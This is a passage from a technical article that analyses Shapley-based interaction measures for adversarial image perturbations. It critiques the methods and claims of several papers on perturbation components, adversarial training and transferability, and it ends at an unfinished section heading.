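Some interactions also come from the definition of the margin. An untargeted margin takes a maximum over the wrong classes, which is a nonlinear step. Suppose "cat" is the correct class and scores 9, while "fox" and "dog" both score 5. One unit raises the fox score by 3 and another raises the dog score by 3, and neither affects the other's class. Either unit alone raises the margin from −4 to −1, and both together leave it at −1, so the index is −3. The two units are redundant only because the margin uses just the highest score among the wrong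 classes. A targeted margin avoids this effect because it contains no maximum.

### Interactions as curvature

For a small perturbation, the index has a simple approximation. Let v(S) be a smooth function L of the image, such as the classification loss, at x + δ_S. Write g for the gradient of L at the clean image and H for its matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian. The entry H_ab gives how fast the slope of L with respect to pixel a changes as pixel b changes. To second order,

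$$L(x+\delta_S) \approx L(x) + \sum_{a \in S} g_a \delta_a + \frac{1}{2} \sum_{a,b \in S} \delta_a H_{ab}\, \delta_b$$

Now put this into the bracket for the pair a, b. The constant L(x) appears twice with a plus and twice with a minus, so it cancels. The gradient terms cancel as well, because each pixel's own effect is the same in every context. Among the quadratic terms, only those that contain both a and b survive. There are two of them, one for each order of the pair, and each carries the factor ½. The result is

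$$I_{ab} \approx \delta_a H_{ab}\, \delta_b$$

The set S has dropped out, so every context gives the same surplus and averaging changes nothing. Adding up the approximation over all ordered pairs gives

$$\sum_{a \neq b} I_{ab} \approx \delta^{\top} H \delta - \sum_a H_{aa}\,\delta_a^2$$

The first term on the right is the second derivative of L along the line from the clean image through the attacked one. Interactions inside a small perturbation therefore measure how much the loss curves in the direction of the attack, excluding the curvature that each pixel produces by itself. If joint effects curve the loss upwards, perturbing the pixels together adds more to the loss than the sum of what each would add alone.

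Under this approximation, interactions also grow with the square of the perturbation's magnitude. Doubling δ quadruples them, even with the same network and attack direction. Wang, Ren and colleagues therefore insist on comparing perturbations of similar magnitude.

The derivation of this result uses the classification loss, but the definition of the index uses the margin, and the two can give different answers. With two classes and a margin m, the usual cross-entropy loss is log(1 + eᵐ). If m is a linear function of the pixels with weights w, no pair has any interaction in the margin. For the loss, however, H_ab = p(1 − p)w_a w_b, where p is the probability of the wrong class. An attacker moves each pixel in the direction of its weight's sign, so δ_a w_a and δ_b w_b are both positive, and the conversion of scores into a loss alone gives every pair a positive interaction.

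The approximation has a more serious problem with the networks that researchers usually attack. Most of them use the ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Their class scores are exactly linear within small regions of input space, so the second derivatives of the scores are zero almost everywhere and undefined at the borders between these regions. Taken literally, the approximation would give no interaction in the margin.

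An actual perturbation can still produce interactions because it is large enough to cross borders between regions. For example, if the margin is max(0, a + b − 1) and the perturbation moves both a and b from 0 to 1, either change alone leaves the margin at 0, but both together raise it to 1. The interaction index is therefore 1, even though the Hessian at the starting point is zero.

Replacing the ReLU with Softplus, the smooth function (1/β) log(1 + e^{βz}), makes second derivatives available everywhere. The constant β sets how sharply the curve bends, and the quality of the approximation depends on it:

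| Version of the example | Actual index | δ_a H_ab δ_b at the clean image |
|---|---|---|
| Softplus, β = 1 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.86 | 0.0005 |
| ReLU | 1 | 0 |

When the bend is gentle, the curvature at the clean image predicts the interaction fairly well. As the bend sharpens and the function approaches the ReLU, the prediction gets worse, because almost all the curvature lies at a border some distance from the clean image.

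Wang, Ren and colleagues trained VGG-16, ResNet-32 and DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 with Softplus instead of ReLU, and found that the entries of the loss Hessian were far below 1 in magnitude. They needed this result for a proof about multi-step attacks, but it doesn't establish how well δ_a H_ab δ_b matches the index on the standard ImageNet networks whose interactions they reported. For those networks, "curvature" is best understood as the combined effect of all the bends that the perturbation crosses, which the Hessian at one point can't measure.

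### The average over all pairs

Calculating one pair's interaction index exactly requires the value of every coalition, and 256 units have 2²⁵⁶ coalitions. Wang, Ren and colleagues therefore used the mean index over all pairs, in which nearly all of these values cancel.

Fix a unit i and add up its interactions with all the others. By the second form of the index, each I_ij is the change in j's Shapley value when i is always present instead of always absent. Efficiency, the axiom that Shapley values add up to the total gain, gives the sum in each case. With i always present, the other units share v(N) − v({i}). With i always absent, they share v(N∖{i}) − v(∅). Therefore

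$$\sum_{j \neq i} I_{ij} = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}) - v(\{i\}) + v(\emptyset)$$

Dividing by n − 1 and averaging over i gives the mean interaction:

$$\mathbb{E}_{i,j}[I_{ij}] = \frac{1}{n-1}\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}) - v(\{i\}) + v(\emptyset)\big]$$

For the three-unit attack, the brackets are 4, 4 and 6. Half their mean is 7/3, which is also the mean of the three indices 1, 3 and 3. With 256 units, the formula needs 514 evaluations of the network: 256 with only one unit perturbed, 256 with all but one perturbed, and one each for the clean and the fully attacked image.

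The formula is exact, but it uses only what unit i adds when it arrives last, v(N) − v(N∖{i}), and what it adds when it arrives first, v({i}) − v(∅). The mean interaction therefore ignores all perturbations between the nearly full and the nearly empty ones. Suppose that any two of four units raise the margin by 6 points, while one unit alone does nothing and a third or fourth adds nothing further. The first and last units to arrive both add 0, so the mean interaction is 0. Yet each pair has a surplus of 6 when the other two units are absent, −6 when one of them is present, and 0 when both are. Splitting the index by the number of other units present would show these values separately.

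Interactions between different pairs can also cancel. If one pair of units has an index of 4, another has an index of −4 and all the remaining pairs are independent, the mean is 0. A mean near 0 could come from an attack whose parts barely interact or from one in which cooperation between some pairs offsets conflict between others. A mean of absolute values would distinguish these cases, but the shortcut can't compute it because it relies on the signed terms cancelling.

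To reduce the amount of computation, Wang, Ren and colleagues divided each image into a 16 × 16 grid and treated the change to each cell as one unit. On an image of 224 × 224 pixels, a cell would hold 196 pixels, and the calculation would omit the interactions among them. They report that adjacent units usually interact much more strongly than distant ones. If the same is true of single pixels, the grid leaves out many of the strongest interactions.

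For perturbations made by projected gradient descent, the reported average interactions are 0.422 on ResNet-34, 0.926 on ResNet-152, 0.909 on DenseNet-121 and 0.784 on DenseNet-201. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the printed formula. With 256 cells, n − 1 is 255, so an average of 0.422 would mean that a typical cell adds about 108 more points of margin when added last than when added first, which is implausible for a single cell. One formula in the appendix omits the factor 1/(n − 1), and the published averages probably omit it too. Each would then be a cell's total interaction with all the other cells, and the mean for a single pair on ResNet-34 would be about 0.0017. Omitting this constant doesn't affect comparisons between attacks that use the same grid, but the numbers shouldn't be read as the interaction strength of a typical pair.

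On ResNet-34, the average fell to −0.012 for an attack designed to transfer better between models. Because of the cancellation just described, an average this close to zero doesn't show that the cells had stopped interacting.

### Other ways to count an interaction

The Shapley interaction index is one of several that researchers use, and the others can give a different size or even a different sign for the same pair. Many of them build on the Harsanyi dividend, named after the economist John Harsanyi. The dividend of a set T is what its members earn together beyond the dividends of all its smaller subsets:

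$$w(T) = \sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|}\, v(R)$$

If v(∅) = 0, the value of any coalition is the sum of the dividends of all its subsets. In the three-unit attack, the dividends are 3 for unit 1, 3 for unit 2, −2 for the pair {1, 2}, 6 for the trio, and 0 for every other set. The pair's dividend describes the interaction between units 1 and 2 only when unit 3 is absent, and the trio's dividend separately accounts for what happens when unit 3 is present.

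The pairwise indices have to do something with the trio's 6 points, and most of the disagreement between them comes from this. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, collect formulas for converting between the main ones. With three players, the formulas reduce to these rules:

- **Shapley interaction index.** Each pair receives its own dividend plus half the trio's. Because this happens for all three pairs, it counts the trio's dividend one and a half times in total. The pairwise indices are averages and don't divide up the gain.
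- **Shapley–Taylor index.** Each pair receives its own dividend plus a third of the trio's, and each unit keeps its own dividend. Everything adds up to the total gain of 10.
- **Faith-Shap.** This index finds the numbers for single units and pairs that best predict all the coalition values, using Shapley-based weights and matching the empty and full coalitions exactly. Each pair receives its own dividend plus half the trio's, and each unit's number falls by a sixth of the trio's dividend to keep the total at 10.

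Integrated Hessians works differently, because it uses partial changes as well as units that are wholly present or absent. It begins with Integrated Gradients, which attributes a change in output by averaging gradients along the straight line from a baseline to the input. Applying the same operation again, to the attribution of unit j, divides that attribution among all the units. If the line runs from the clean image x to the attacked image x + δ, the entry for two different units is

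$$a_{ij} = \delta_i\delta_j \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial^2 f(x + st\,\delta)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\, st\; ds\, dt$$

Each unit also has an entry with itself, and all the entries together add up to the change in output. To calculate them for the example, we must specify what happens between absence and presence. Let u₁, u₂ and u₃ run from 0 to 1, and let the gain be 3u₁ + 3u₂ − 2u₁u₂ + 6u₁u₂u₃, which matches the table at all eight coalitions. The measures then give:

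| Measure | Units 1 and 2 | Units 1 and 3 | Units 2 and 3 | Units 1, 2, 3 singly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi dividend | −2 | 0 | 0 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 3.17, 3.17, 0.67 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4, 4, 2 (Shapley values) |
| Faith-Shap | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2, 2, −1 |

The interaction between units 1 and 2 is negative, zero or positive depending on the measure. The dividend of −2 shows that the two blocks duplicate each other when nothing else has changed. The Shapley interaction index averages over contexts, and on average the cooperation that needs unit 3 outweighs the duplication.

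Faith-Shap and the Shapley interaction index agree on the pairs here only because there are three players. With four, they would give a pair different shares of the four-way dividend, 3/10 and 1/3 respectively. Faith-Shap gives unit 3 an individual value of −1, even though that unit never lowers the margin, because this helps reduce the total squared error across coalitions. If we predict each coalition's value by adding the numbers for its units and pairs, Faith-Shap is off by 1 point for six of the eight coalitions. Shapley–Taylor is exact for single units but off by 2 points for every pair, which gives a larger total squared error.

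If no group larger than two had a dividend, all the measures except Integrated Hessians would agree on every pair. Integrated Hessians would differ because it assigns half of a simple product to the pair and a quarter to each unit's own entry. If the margin followed such a product between the four images in the first cat example, it would give the pair 2 points instead of 4. The difference comes from a convention about where to record a joint effect, but someone comparing the raw numbers could mistake it for weaker cooperation.

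Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. They survey attributions to single features, but the table shows the same problem for pairs, where an interaction of zero has no definite meaning until the researcher names the index and the game.

Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, extend Integrated Hessians to three or more features by repeating its operation. Summing the third-order entries over one index gives the second-order ones, and summing again gives the ordinary attributions. In one test, they fitted a Gaussian process, a smooth statistical model, to 500 noisy data points generated from a formula with eight inputs. The formula added two products of three inputs, one product of two inputs and two single inputs.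 The second- and third-order attributions recovered its pattern of products. They also applied second-order attributions to a model of Taipei house prices with six inputs, in which distance to the metro, the number of nearby shops and latitude seemed to act jointly. Both models were small and smooth, so neither test involved the ReLU problem. The amount of computation also rises quickly with order, since n features have n³ third-order entries.

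### Estimating interactions among hundreds of features

Listing every possible interaction soon becomes impractical. A thousand words contain 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that a framework for computing many of the earlier indices could handle only about 20 features, and that the benchmarks in the shapiq software library also stopped there. SPEX is a competing method, but its account fits the growth in the number of coalitions.

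SPEX avoids the list by assuming that only a few interactions matter. It writes the value of a coalition as a sum of parity functions, a form of Fourier transform:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T} F(T)\,(-1)^{|S \cap T|}$$

Each coefficient F(T) corresponds to a group of features T, and its term changes sign whenever one feature in T is added or removed. The algorithm finds the large coefficients in three stages.

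1. It evaluates the model on carefully chosen masks, which hide some features and leave others in place. This sorts the coefficients into bins and reveals only the sum in each. If few coefficients are large, many bins contain just one.
2. It evaluates shifted copies of the masks, in which chosen features switch between hidden and visible. The lone large coefficient in a bin keeps or reverses its sign in each copy, depending on how many switched features belong to its group. The pattern of signs therefore identifies the group. An error-correcting code determines the shifts, so the method can tolerate some wrong signs.
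3. It subtracts each coefficient it has found from the other bins that contain it. This can leave a different large coefficient alone in a bin, and the search continues.

With the published settings, the number of evaluations is about 3 × 2⁸ × 5 × log₂ n. It grows very slowly with input length, from roughly 25,000 for 100 features to 38,000 for 1,000. Kang and colleagues measured accuracy by R² on randomly masked inputs, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always predicting a constant. On inputs too long for the older interaction methods, SPEX reconstructed language model outputs up to about 20% better than methods that give each word or sentence a single number.

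In Kang and colleagues' opening example, "Her acting never fails to impress", single-word attributions assign positive sentiment to "never" and "fails", but hiding "never" turns the model's score negative, so the positive effect comes from the combination. They also gave GPT-4o mini an altered trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, and asked whether one should not pull the lever. The model answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a negative interaction among four words: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the familiar puzzle. The interaction shows that these words jointly push the model towards the wrong answer, but it doesn't by itself show that memorization is the reason.

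SPEX was also tested on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, with the necessary sentences marked by human annotators. Its interactions recovered more of these sentences than rival indices did. In one case with 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction contained exactly the three marked ones. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that a flat list of annotations is a poor match for interactions, and that SPEX was tested on only a handful of datasets. The recovery score supports the first objection because it measures what fraction of the sentences in each reported interaction were marked. An interaction consisting of one marked sentence therefore gets full credit without any evidence of a joint effect.

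ProxySPEX needs fewer evaluations than SPEX because it also uses the fact that when a group of features has a large coefficient, the smaller groups made by removing one feature usually do too. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues ran SPEX until it explained over 90% of the variation in two models' outputs, then examined the groups with the largest coefficients. On average, more than 80% of the smaller groups also had large coefficients. Decision trees learn such nested patterns easily, so ProxySPEX evaluates the model on random masks, fits boosted decision trees to the results and calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly. It matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth of the evaluations, and keeping around 200 coefficients was enough. The gain in running time was smaller, about threefold for a small text classifier and fivefold for a model of images and captions.

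The Fourier form produces some of the nesting automatically, so the nesting is weaker evidence about the models than it may appear. Suppose three words have an effect only when all are present, so only the full group has a nonzero dividend. In Fourier form, this effect spreads over all eight subsets of the three words with equal magnitude. The spectrum looks perfectly nested, although no smaller group has any effect. High nesting therefore doesn't show that the model builds large interactions out of smaller ones, but it does make the trees a good tool. The trees did poorly when Butler, Agarwal and colleagues constructed functions from isolated five-feature parity terms, which have no nesting even in Fourier form.

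Both methods hide parts of an input, but they use only coalition values, so they could also be applied to the units of a perturbation. For a 16 × 16 grid, SPEX would need about 31,000 evaluations of the attacked network, and ProxySPEX would need between 4,096 and 16,384 at the sampling rates tested in its paper. Both need far more evaluations than the 514 for the mean interaction, but they would identify particular groups of cells. Formulas can then convert the coefficients into any of the indices above without further evaluations.

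Such an estimate could still be wrong for contexts in which almost none or almost all of the cells are present. A random mask of 256 cells almost always leaves between 100 and 156 of them present, so both the fit and the R² score depend on perturbations with about half their cells. The Shapley interaction index gives every context size the same total weight, and its mean over pairs depends only on the nearly empty and nearly full contexts. A fitted model could therefore predict randomly masked perturbations almost perfectly and still give the wrong mean interaction. Checking the model against the 514 evaluations used in the exact shortcut would reveal such an error with little extra computation.

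## Groups of perturbed pixels that act together

A pairwise index can show that two units act together, but an attack may depend on dozens of units at once. Wang, Lin and colleagues therefore tried to split a perturbation into perturbation components, groups of units that interact strongly with each other and weakly with units in other groups. If this works, a researcher could describe an attack as a few nearly independent parts instead of thousands of pixel changes.

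### Building the components

They start from a finished L2 perturbation, made with the targeted C&W attack, and treat each block of 4 × 4 pixels as one unit. The game is that of perturbation attribution, with the target class's margin over the true class as the coalition value. For a group S, they measure interaction as

$$I[S] = \phi'_S - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i$$

Here φ_i is the Shapley value of unit i, and φ'_S is the Shapley value of the group when its members merge into one player. They interpret a positive I[S] as cooperation and a negative value as conflict, and measure the strength of the interaction by the absolute value of I[S].

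The clustering algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the Shapley value of every current component. In the first round, each component is a single block.
2. Form candidates by randomly joining neighbouring components in groups of four, and calculate I[S] for each. Continue with new random groupings until the candidates cover more than 90% of the components.
3. Merge the candidates whose |I[S]| exceeds a threshold γ, starting with the largest.
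4. Use the merged groups as the components of the next round.

The groups grow from 4 blocks to 16 to 64, and then the algorithm stops. It discards blocks that never join a group, so the final components may not cover the whole perturbation.

Two approximations make this computationally feasible. The first is the slicing method described earlier, which divides each pixel's change into K equal slices. For a merged group, one slice contains a small part of the change to every pixel in the group, and its estimated contribution is the sum of those pixels' gradient terms.

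The second approximation evaluates many candidates at once. With m components, evaluating each candidate separately would take a number of network passes that grows with m². Wang, Lin and colleagues instead merge half of the components into candidates simultaneously. About eight random groupings cover all the candidates, and the computation grows roughly in proportion to m.

This shortcut changes the quantity, because merging one group also affects the shares of the others. Suppose an attack gains 1 point only when all four of its units are present. Each unit's Shapley value is 1/4. If only units 1 and 2 merge, three players remain and the pair gets 1/3, so I[S] is 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. If units 3 and 4 merge at the same time, two players remain and each pair gets 1/2, so I[S] is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0.

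### Components before and after adversarial training

Wang, Lin and colleagues used ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet. They trained one version of each normally and another with the adversarial training method of Mądry and colleagues, using CUB200-2011 (birds) and Pascal VOC 2012 (everyday objects). On the bird dataset, both versions classified only 10 of the 200 species.

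They counted a component as foreground if more than half of its pixels lay on the object. They also removed each component from the full perturbation and compared how much the true class's score and the target class's score changed. If the true class's score changed more, they classified the component as mainly lowering that score. Each cell gives the percentage for the normal network, then for the adversarially trained one.

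| Dataset | Network | Mainly in the foreground | Mainly lowers the true class's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200-2011 | ResNet-18 | 63.8 / 80.8 | 62.8 / 77.9 |
| CUB200-2011 | ResNet-34 | 69.0 / 78.6 | 44.0 / 68.4 |
| CUB200-2011 | ResNet-50 | 62.6 / 84.9 | 58.2 / 82.8 |
| Pascal VOC | ResNet-18 | 55.6 / 90.4 | 34.9 / 55.3 |
| Pascal VOC | ResNet-34 | 66.2 / 85.7 | 43.8 / 63.1 |
| Pascal VOC | ResNet-50 | 60.8 / 89.2 | 31.6 / 48.2 |

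Both percentages rise with adversarial training in all six comparisons. Wang, Lin and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained networks focus mainly on the foreground, and that attacks on them work more by suppressing the true class than by promoting the target. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified Game-Theoretic View of Adversarial Perturbations and Robustness*, explain adversarial training differently, using category-specific interactions that involve little context.

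### How much foreground chance would give

The images were again crops of the object's bounding box, so foreground filled a large part of each one. Wang, Lin and colleagues don't report how much, but an ellipse that touches all four sides of its box covers 79% of it, and a diamond covers half. The normal networks' results, between 56% and 69%, fall between these two figures, so their components may not favor the object at all.

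The majority rule makes the chance level harder to estimate. If a component is a compact patch, it lies almost wholly on or off the object, so the percentage of foreground components should roughly equal the object's share of the image. If its 64 blocks are scattered, the rule exaggerates small differences in where they lie. When blocks are placed independently, a 53% chance of each landing on the object makes about 64% of components count as foreground, and a 57% chance makes about 84% count. On average, 63% of components counted as foreground with normal training and 85% with adversarial training. The actual shift in block placement could therefore range from about 4 percentage points to more than 20.

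The comparison between the two kinds of training is stronger than either percentage alone, because the objects fill the same share of the crops for both. But the difference may have little to do with interactions. An attack on an adversarially trained network may put more of its perturbation on the object. Interactions also tend to grow with the size of the perturbation, so the largest values of |I[S]| would then occur on the object too. Wang, Lin and colleagues could have tested this by randomly grouping neighbouring blocks of the same perturbations and counting how many groups lay in the foreground. Without that control, the result is decent evidence that adversarial training moves the important perturbations towards the object, but weak evidence that it changes how they interact.

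The threshold γ adds to this problem. Wang, Lin and colleagues set it so that 20% of the candidates pass in the first round and 50% in later rounds, whatever the strength of the interactions. A network whose pixels barely interact would therefore produce components just as readily as one whose pixels interact strongly, so finding components doesn't show how strongly a network's pixels interact.

### Lowering one score or raising another

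The second column of results depends heavily on the dataset. Normal networks average 55% on the birds and 37% on Pascal VOC. Adversarial training raises the Pascal VOC average by about 19 points, roughly the same as the difference between the datasets, but slightly more than half of the components in the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on Pascal VOC still mainly affected the target's score. "More than before" therefore accurately describes the effect of adversarial training here, but "instead of raising the target" is too strong.

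The classification also compares absolute changes in the scores, ignoring whether they rise or fall. Suppose a component raises the true class's score by 3 and the target's by 2. It hinders the attack, but the published rule would count it among the components that mainly lower the true class's score, because 3 is larger than 2. The percentages don't show how often this happened.

Comparing the two scores has a more basic problem. Adding the same number to every class score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, and the usual training loss depends only on those probabilities. A component that changes the true score by −2 and the target score by +1 would count as lowering the true class. If it also raised every score by 2, the changes would become 0 and +3, and it would count as raising the target, even though the probabilities would be the same. Measuring each score relative to the average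 over all classes would remove this ambiguity, but Wang, Lin and colleagues used the raw scores.

### Why the components don't match visual concepts

The components did not correspond to parts of the object. In a photograph of a girl, for example, one component covered her neck, her hair and other areas without a clear meaning. Wang, Lin and colleagues show more examples in their supplement and describe the mismatch as typical, though they judged it by eye.

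This result fits the idea that networks rely on patterns that mean nothing to people, but the algorithm would probably produce such shapes anyway. Every final component has the same size, 64 blocks or 1,024 pixels, whereas an eye and a wing differ in size. The random groupings also determine which neighbours can merge, and a poor grouping in the first round carries over into the next two. Because only neighbours can merge, the algorithm also could never directly join two distant blocks that depend on each other.

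### A positive value does not mean cooperation

The main weakness is in the group measure itself. To see it, take an attack with three units that gains 1 point only when all three are present. Any two of them clearly need each other. The calculation for units 1 and 2 goes as follows:

1. The three units are interchangeable and share 1 point, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. The sum for units 1 and 2 is 2/3.
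2. If units 1 and 2 merge, two players remain, the merged pair and unit 3. The attack needs both, so each gets 1/2.
3. The group measure is therefore I[S] = 1/2 − 2/3 = −1/6.

Under the published interpretation, units 1 and 2 conflict. But their surplus is 0 without unit 3 and 1 with it, so the standard pairwise index, which averages the two, is +1/2.

The discrepancy arises because the two methods subtract different values. The standard index subtracts what each unit is worth when the other is missing, which is 0 here. The group measure subtracts ordinary Shapley values, which already include the units' shares of their joint effect. The formula that Wang, Lin and colleagues give for φ_i averages over all contexts, including those that contain other members of the group, and the pseudocode in the supplement uses the same subtraction. However, they describe φ_i as the value of a pixel that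 contributes "independently", which could suggest the standard version.

For a pair in any three-unit attack, collecting the terms gives a simple result:

$$I[\{1,2\}] = \tfrac{1}{6}\big(\text{surplus without unit 3} - \text{surplus with unit 3}\big)$$

So the measure depends on how unit 3 changes the interaction between units 1 and 2, not on the interaction's average size or sign.

| When the attack gains 1 point | Surplus of units 1 and 2 without unit 3 | Surplus with unit 3 | Standard index | I[S] |
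|---|---|---|---|---|
| all three units are present | 0 | 1 | +1/2 | −1/6 |
| at least one unit is present | −1 | 0 | −1/2 | −1/6 |
| at least two units are present | 1 | −1 | 0 | +1/3 |
| units 1 and 2 are present | 1 | 1 | +1 | 0 |

The group measure gives the first two rows the same value, although in one attack every unit is indispensable and in the other the units completely duplicate each other. In the last row, units 1 and 2 have no effect without each other and unit 3 is irrelevant, yet the measure is 0.

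Game theorists knew about this behavior long before 2021. *The Shapley Group Value* (Flores, Molina and Tejada, 2014) studies the same difference and calls it "profitability", meaning what a group gains by bargaining as a single player. It cites a result from Segal (2003) that merging two players is profitable if outsiders reduce the complementarity between them, and unprofitable if outsiders increase it. For example, three people who can each veto a deal get a third each. If two of them merge, they have one veto instead of two, and their combined share falls from two thirds to half. A negative value therefore shows that two players lose by merging, but they may still work together well.

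### What the measure counts in larger groups

The Harsanyi dividends w(T) introduced earlier extend the calculation to groups of any size, because the Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the members of its set T. Suppose T has a members inside the group S and b members outside it, with a at least 1. Before merging, the members inside get a/(a + b) of the dividend. After merging, they count as one player among b + 1, so they get 1/(b + 1). Subtracting the first fraction from the second and adding up over all such sets gives

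$$I[S] = -\sum_{T} \frac{(a-1)\,b}{(a+b)(b+1)}\; w(T)$$

The fraction is zero when a = 1 or b = 0, so a joint effect counts only if it involves at least two members of the group and at least one non-member, and it counts with the opposite sign.

I[S] is always 0 for the whole perturbation, because there are no units outside it. This also follows from the efficiency axiom, since the merged player's value and the sum of the separate units' values both equal the same total. If every joint effect in the attack involves only two units, I[S] is 0 for every group, however strong those effects are. *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (Kępczyński and Skibski, 2025) makes the same point about a game on a network whose value comes only from links between pairs. In that game, the merged value equals the sum of the individual values and leaves out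 all dependencies between the players.

The clustering algorithm can therefore miss a group that fits the definition of a component exactly. For example, four neighbouring blocks might add 10 points of margin together, add nothing in any smaller combination, and not interact with the rest of the perturbation. Each block then has a Shapley value of 2.5 and the merged group has a value of 10, so I[S] is 0 and the algorithm has no basis for merging them. Using the absolute value of I[S] avoids the problem with its sign, but it can't recover an effect that has already cancelled.

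The theory has better alternatives. Kępczyński and Skibski distinguish values that measure a group's total worth from values that measure its synergy. The merged Shapley value measures worth, and its counterpart for synergy is the interaction index of Grabisch and Roubens. *Group Vitality Indices* (2026) also lists merging and the interaction index as separate definitions. For a group of four, the interaction index counts only effects that involve all four members.

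A smaller change would also work. One could keep φ'_S but subtract the value that each unit has when all the other members of the group are absent. For two units, this is the standard pairwise index. For larger groups, the same calculation with dividends gives

$$\sum_{T:\,a \ge 2} \frac{w(T)}{b+1}$$

Every joint effect that involves at least two members now keeps its sign, and effects that involve only members count in full. The four blocks above would score 10. It would be reasonable to read a positive total as cooperation, although the total is still an average and could hide some conflict.

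### What the slices do to the estimate

The values that Wang, Lin and colleagues computed may differ from the measure defined in their paper, because they estimated both terms of I[S] from slices. As the number of slices grows, the estimates approach averages of gradients along the line from the clean image to the attacked one. With these averages, a group's share is the sum of its pixels' shares, so the difference between the two terms approaches zero for every group.

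The three-unit attack shows how fast this happens. Let u₁, u₂ and u₃ run from 0 to 1 as the units change, and let the gain be their product. The slicing method gives each separate unit an expected value of 1/3 for any K. For the merged pair, the gradient has to be taken before the current slice is added, so only K − 1 of the pair's K slices can be present. This lowers its expected value to

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{K}\right), \qquad \text{so that} \qquad I[\{1,2\}] \approx -\frac{2}{3K}$$

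The estimate is −0.67 with one slice, −0.07 with ten and −0.007 with a hundred, while the exact group measure is −0.17. Wang, Lin and colleagues give no value for K or for the number of samples, so the size of this effect in their experiment is unknown. Because γ passes a fixed percentage of the candidates, the algorithm would return components even if every score were close to zero.

Their procedure could also keep the scores away from zero. To stabilize the results, they always kept the nearest component of each member present while estimating a candidate's value, but they don't mention doing so for the separate values that they subtract. Suppose units 1 and 2 don't interact with each other, but each adds 1 point when a neighbouring unit 3 is present. Their ordinary Shapley values are 1/2 each. If unit 3 is always present for the merged pair, the pair's value is 2, and the score is 2 −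 (1/2 + 1/2) = +1. The score would then be high because both units depend on the same neighbour, although they have no joint effect of their own.

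## Interactions and the transfer of attacks between models

Wang, Ren and colleagues used interactions to explain why some perturbations fool models the attacker has never seen. They claim that a perturbation transfers better when its units interact less.

This is plausible because a perturbation whose parts depend on each other has more ways to fail when the model changes, as the cat photograph shows. In the original attack, both blocks are needed, so the attack fails on a second model that responds to only one of them. In the version where the blocks duplicate each other, either one is enough, so the second model would still make a mistake.

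Wang, Ren and colleagues reach their claim by a different route:

1. Multi-step attacks produce stronger interactions than single-step attacks.
2. Multi-step attacks overfit the source model, so their perturbations transfer worse.
3. Interactions and transferability are therefore negatively correlated.

Wang, Ren and colleagues prove that extra attack steps raise interactions, but their proof relies on several approximations. They take the finding that multi-step attacks transfer worse from experiments by Xie and colleagues (2019), and it has exceptions. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, for example, a ten-step attack with momentum transferred slightly better from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 than the single-step attack did. The correlation between higher interactions and worse transfer is a hypothesis, because two things that go together in one comparison may not go together in others.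 Multi-step attacks also differ from single-step ones in other ways, such as how far they raise the source model's loss. In their introduction, Wang, Ren and colleagues write that they "partially prove" the correlation, which is more accurate than the "prove" in their abstract.

### Why extra steps raise interactions

An example with two pixels shows what the extra steps do. Suppose the source model's loss rises above its clean value by

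$$g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta, \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Because this loss is quadratic, the curvature formula gives the interaction exactly, as 0.5 δ₁δ₂. The gradient at δ is g + Hδ. The multi-step attacker takes two steps, each 0.5 times the current gradient. The single-step attacker takes one step of 1 times the clean gradient g, so both attackers have the same total step size.

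| Clean gradient g | δ after one step | δ after two steps | Interaction, one step | Interaction, two steps | Two steps, rescaled to the one-step L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1.125, 1.125) | 0.5 | 0.633 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0.125) | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0615 |

For g = (1, 1), both attacks move in the same direction, and the interaction rises only because the perturbation grows. The difference vanishes when the perturbations have the same size. For g = (1, 0), the attacks move in different directions. The clean gradient is zero for the second pixel, so the single-step attack changes only the first. Once the first pixel has moved, changing the second also raises the loss, so the two-step attack changes both.

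The eigenvectors of H, which are the directions that H stretches without turning, explain the difference. Along (1, 1) the loss curves upwards, with eigenvalue 0.5. Along (1, −1) it curves downwards, with eigenvalue −0.5. An attack with m steps of size α multiplies the part of g along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by

$$\frac{(1+\alpha\lambda)^m - 1}{\lambda}$$

In the example, this factor is 1.125 for the upward direction and 0.875 for the downward one. With a single step, it is 1 for both. The gradient (1, 1) lies along the upward direction, so extra steps only lengthen it. The gradient (1, 0) is an equal mixture of the two directions, so extra steps tilt it towards the upward one, where the two pixels reinforce each other.

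The same group derived this factor in a follow-up paper, *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The factor grows with λ as long as the steps are small, so extra steps always tilt a perturbation towards upward curvature. They used this to show that the multi-step attack has the larger sum of interactions even when both perturbations have the same L2 norm.

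### What the proofs leave out

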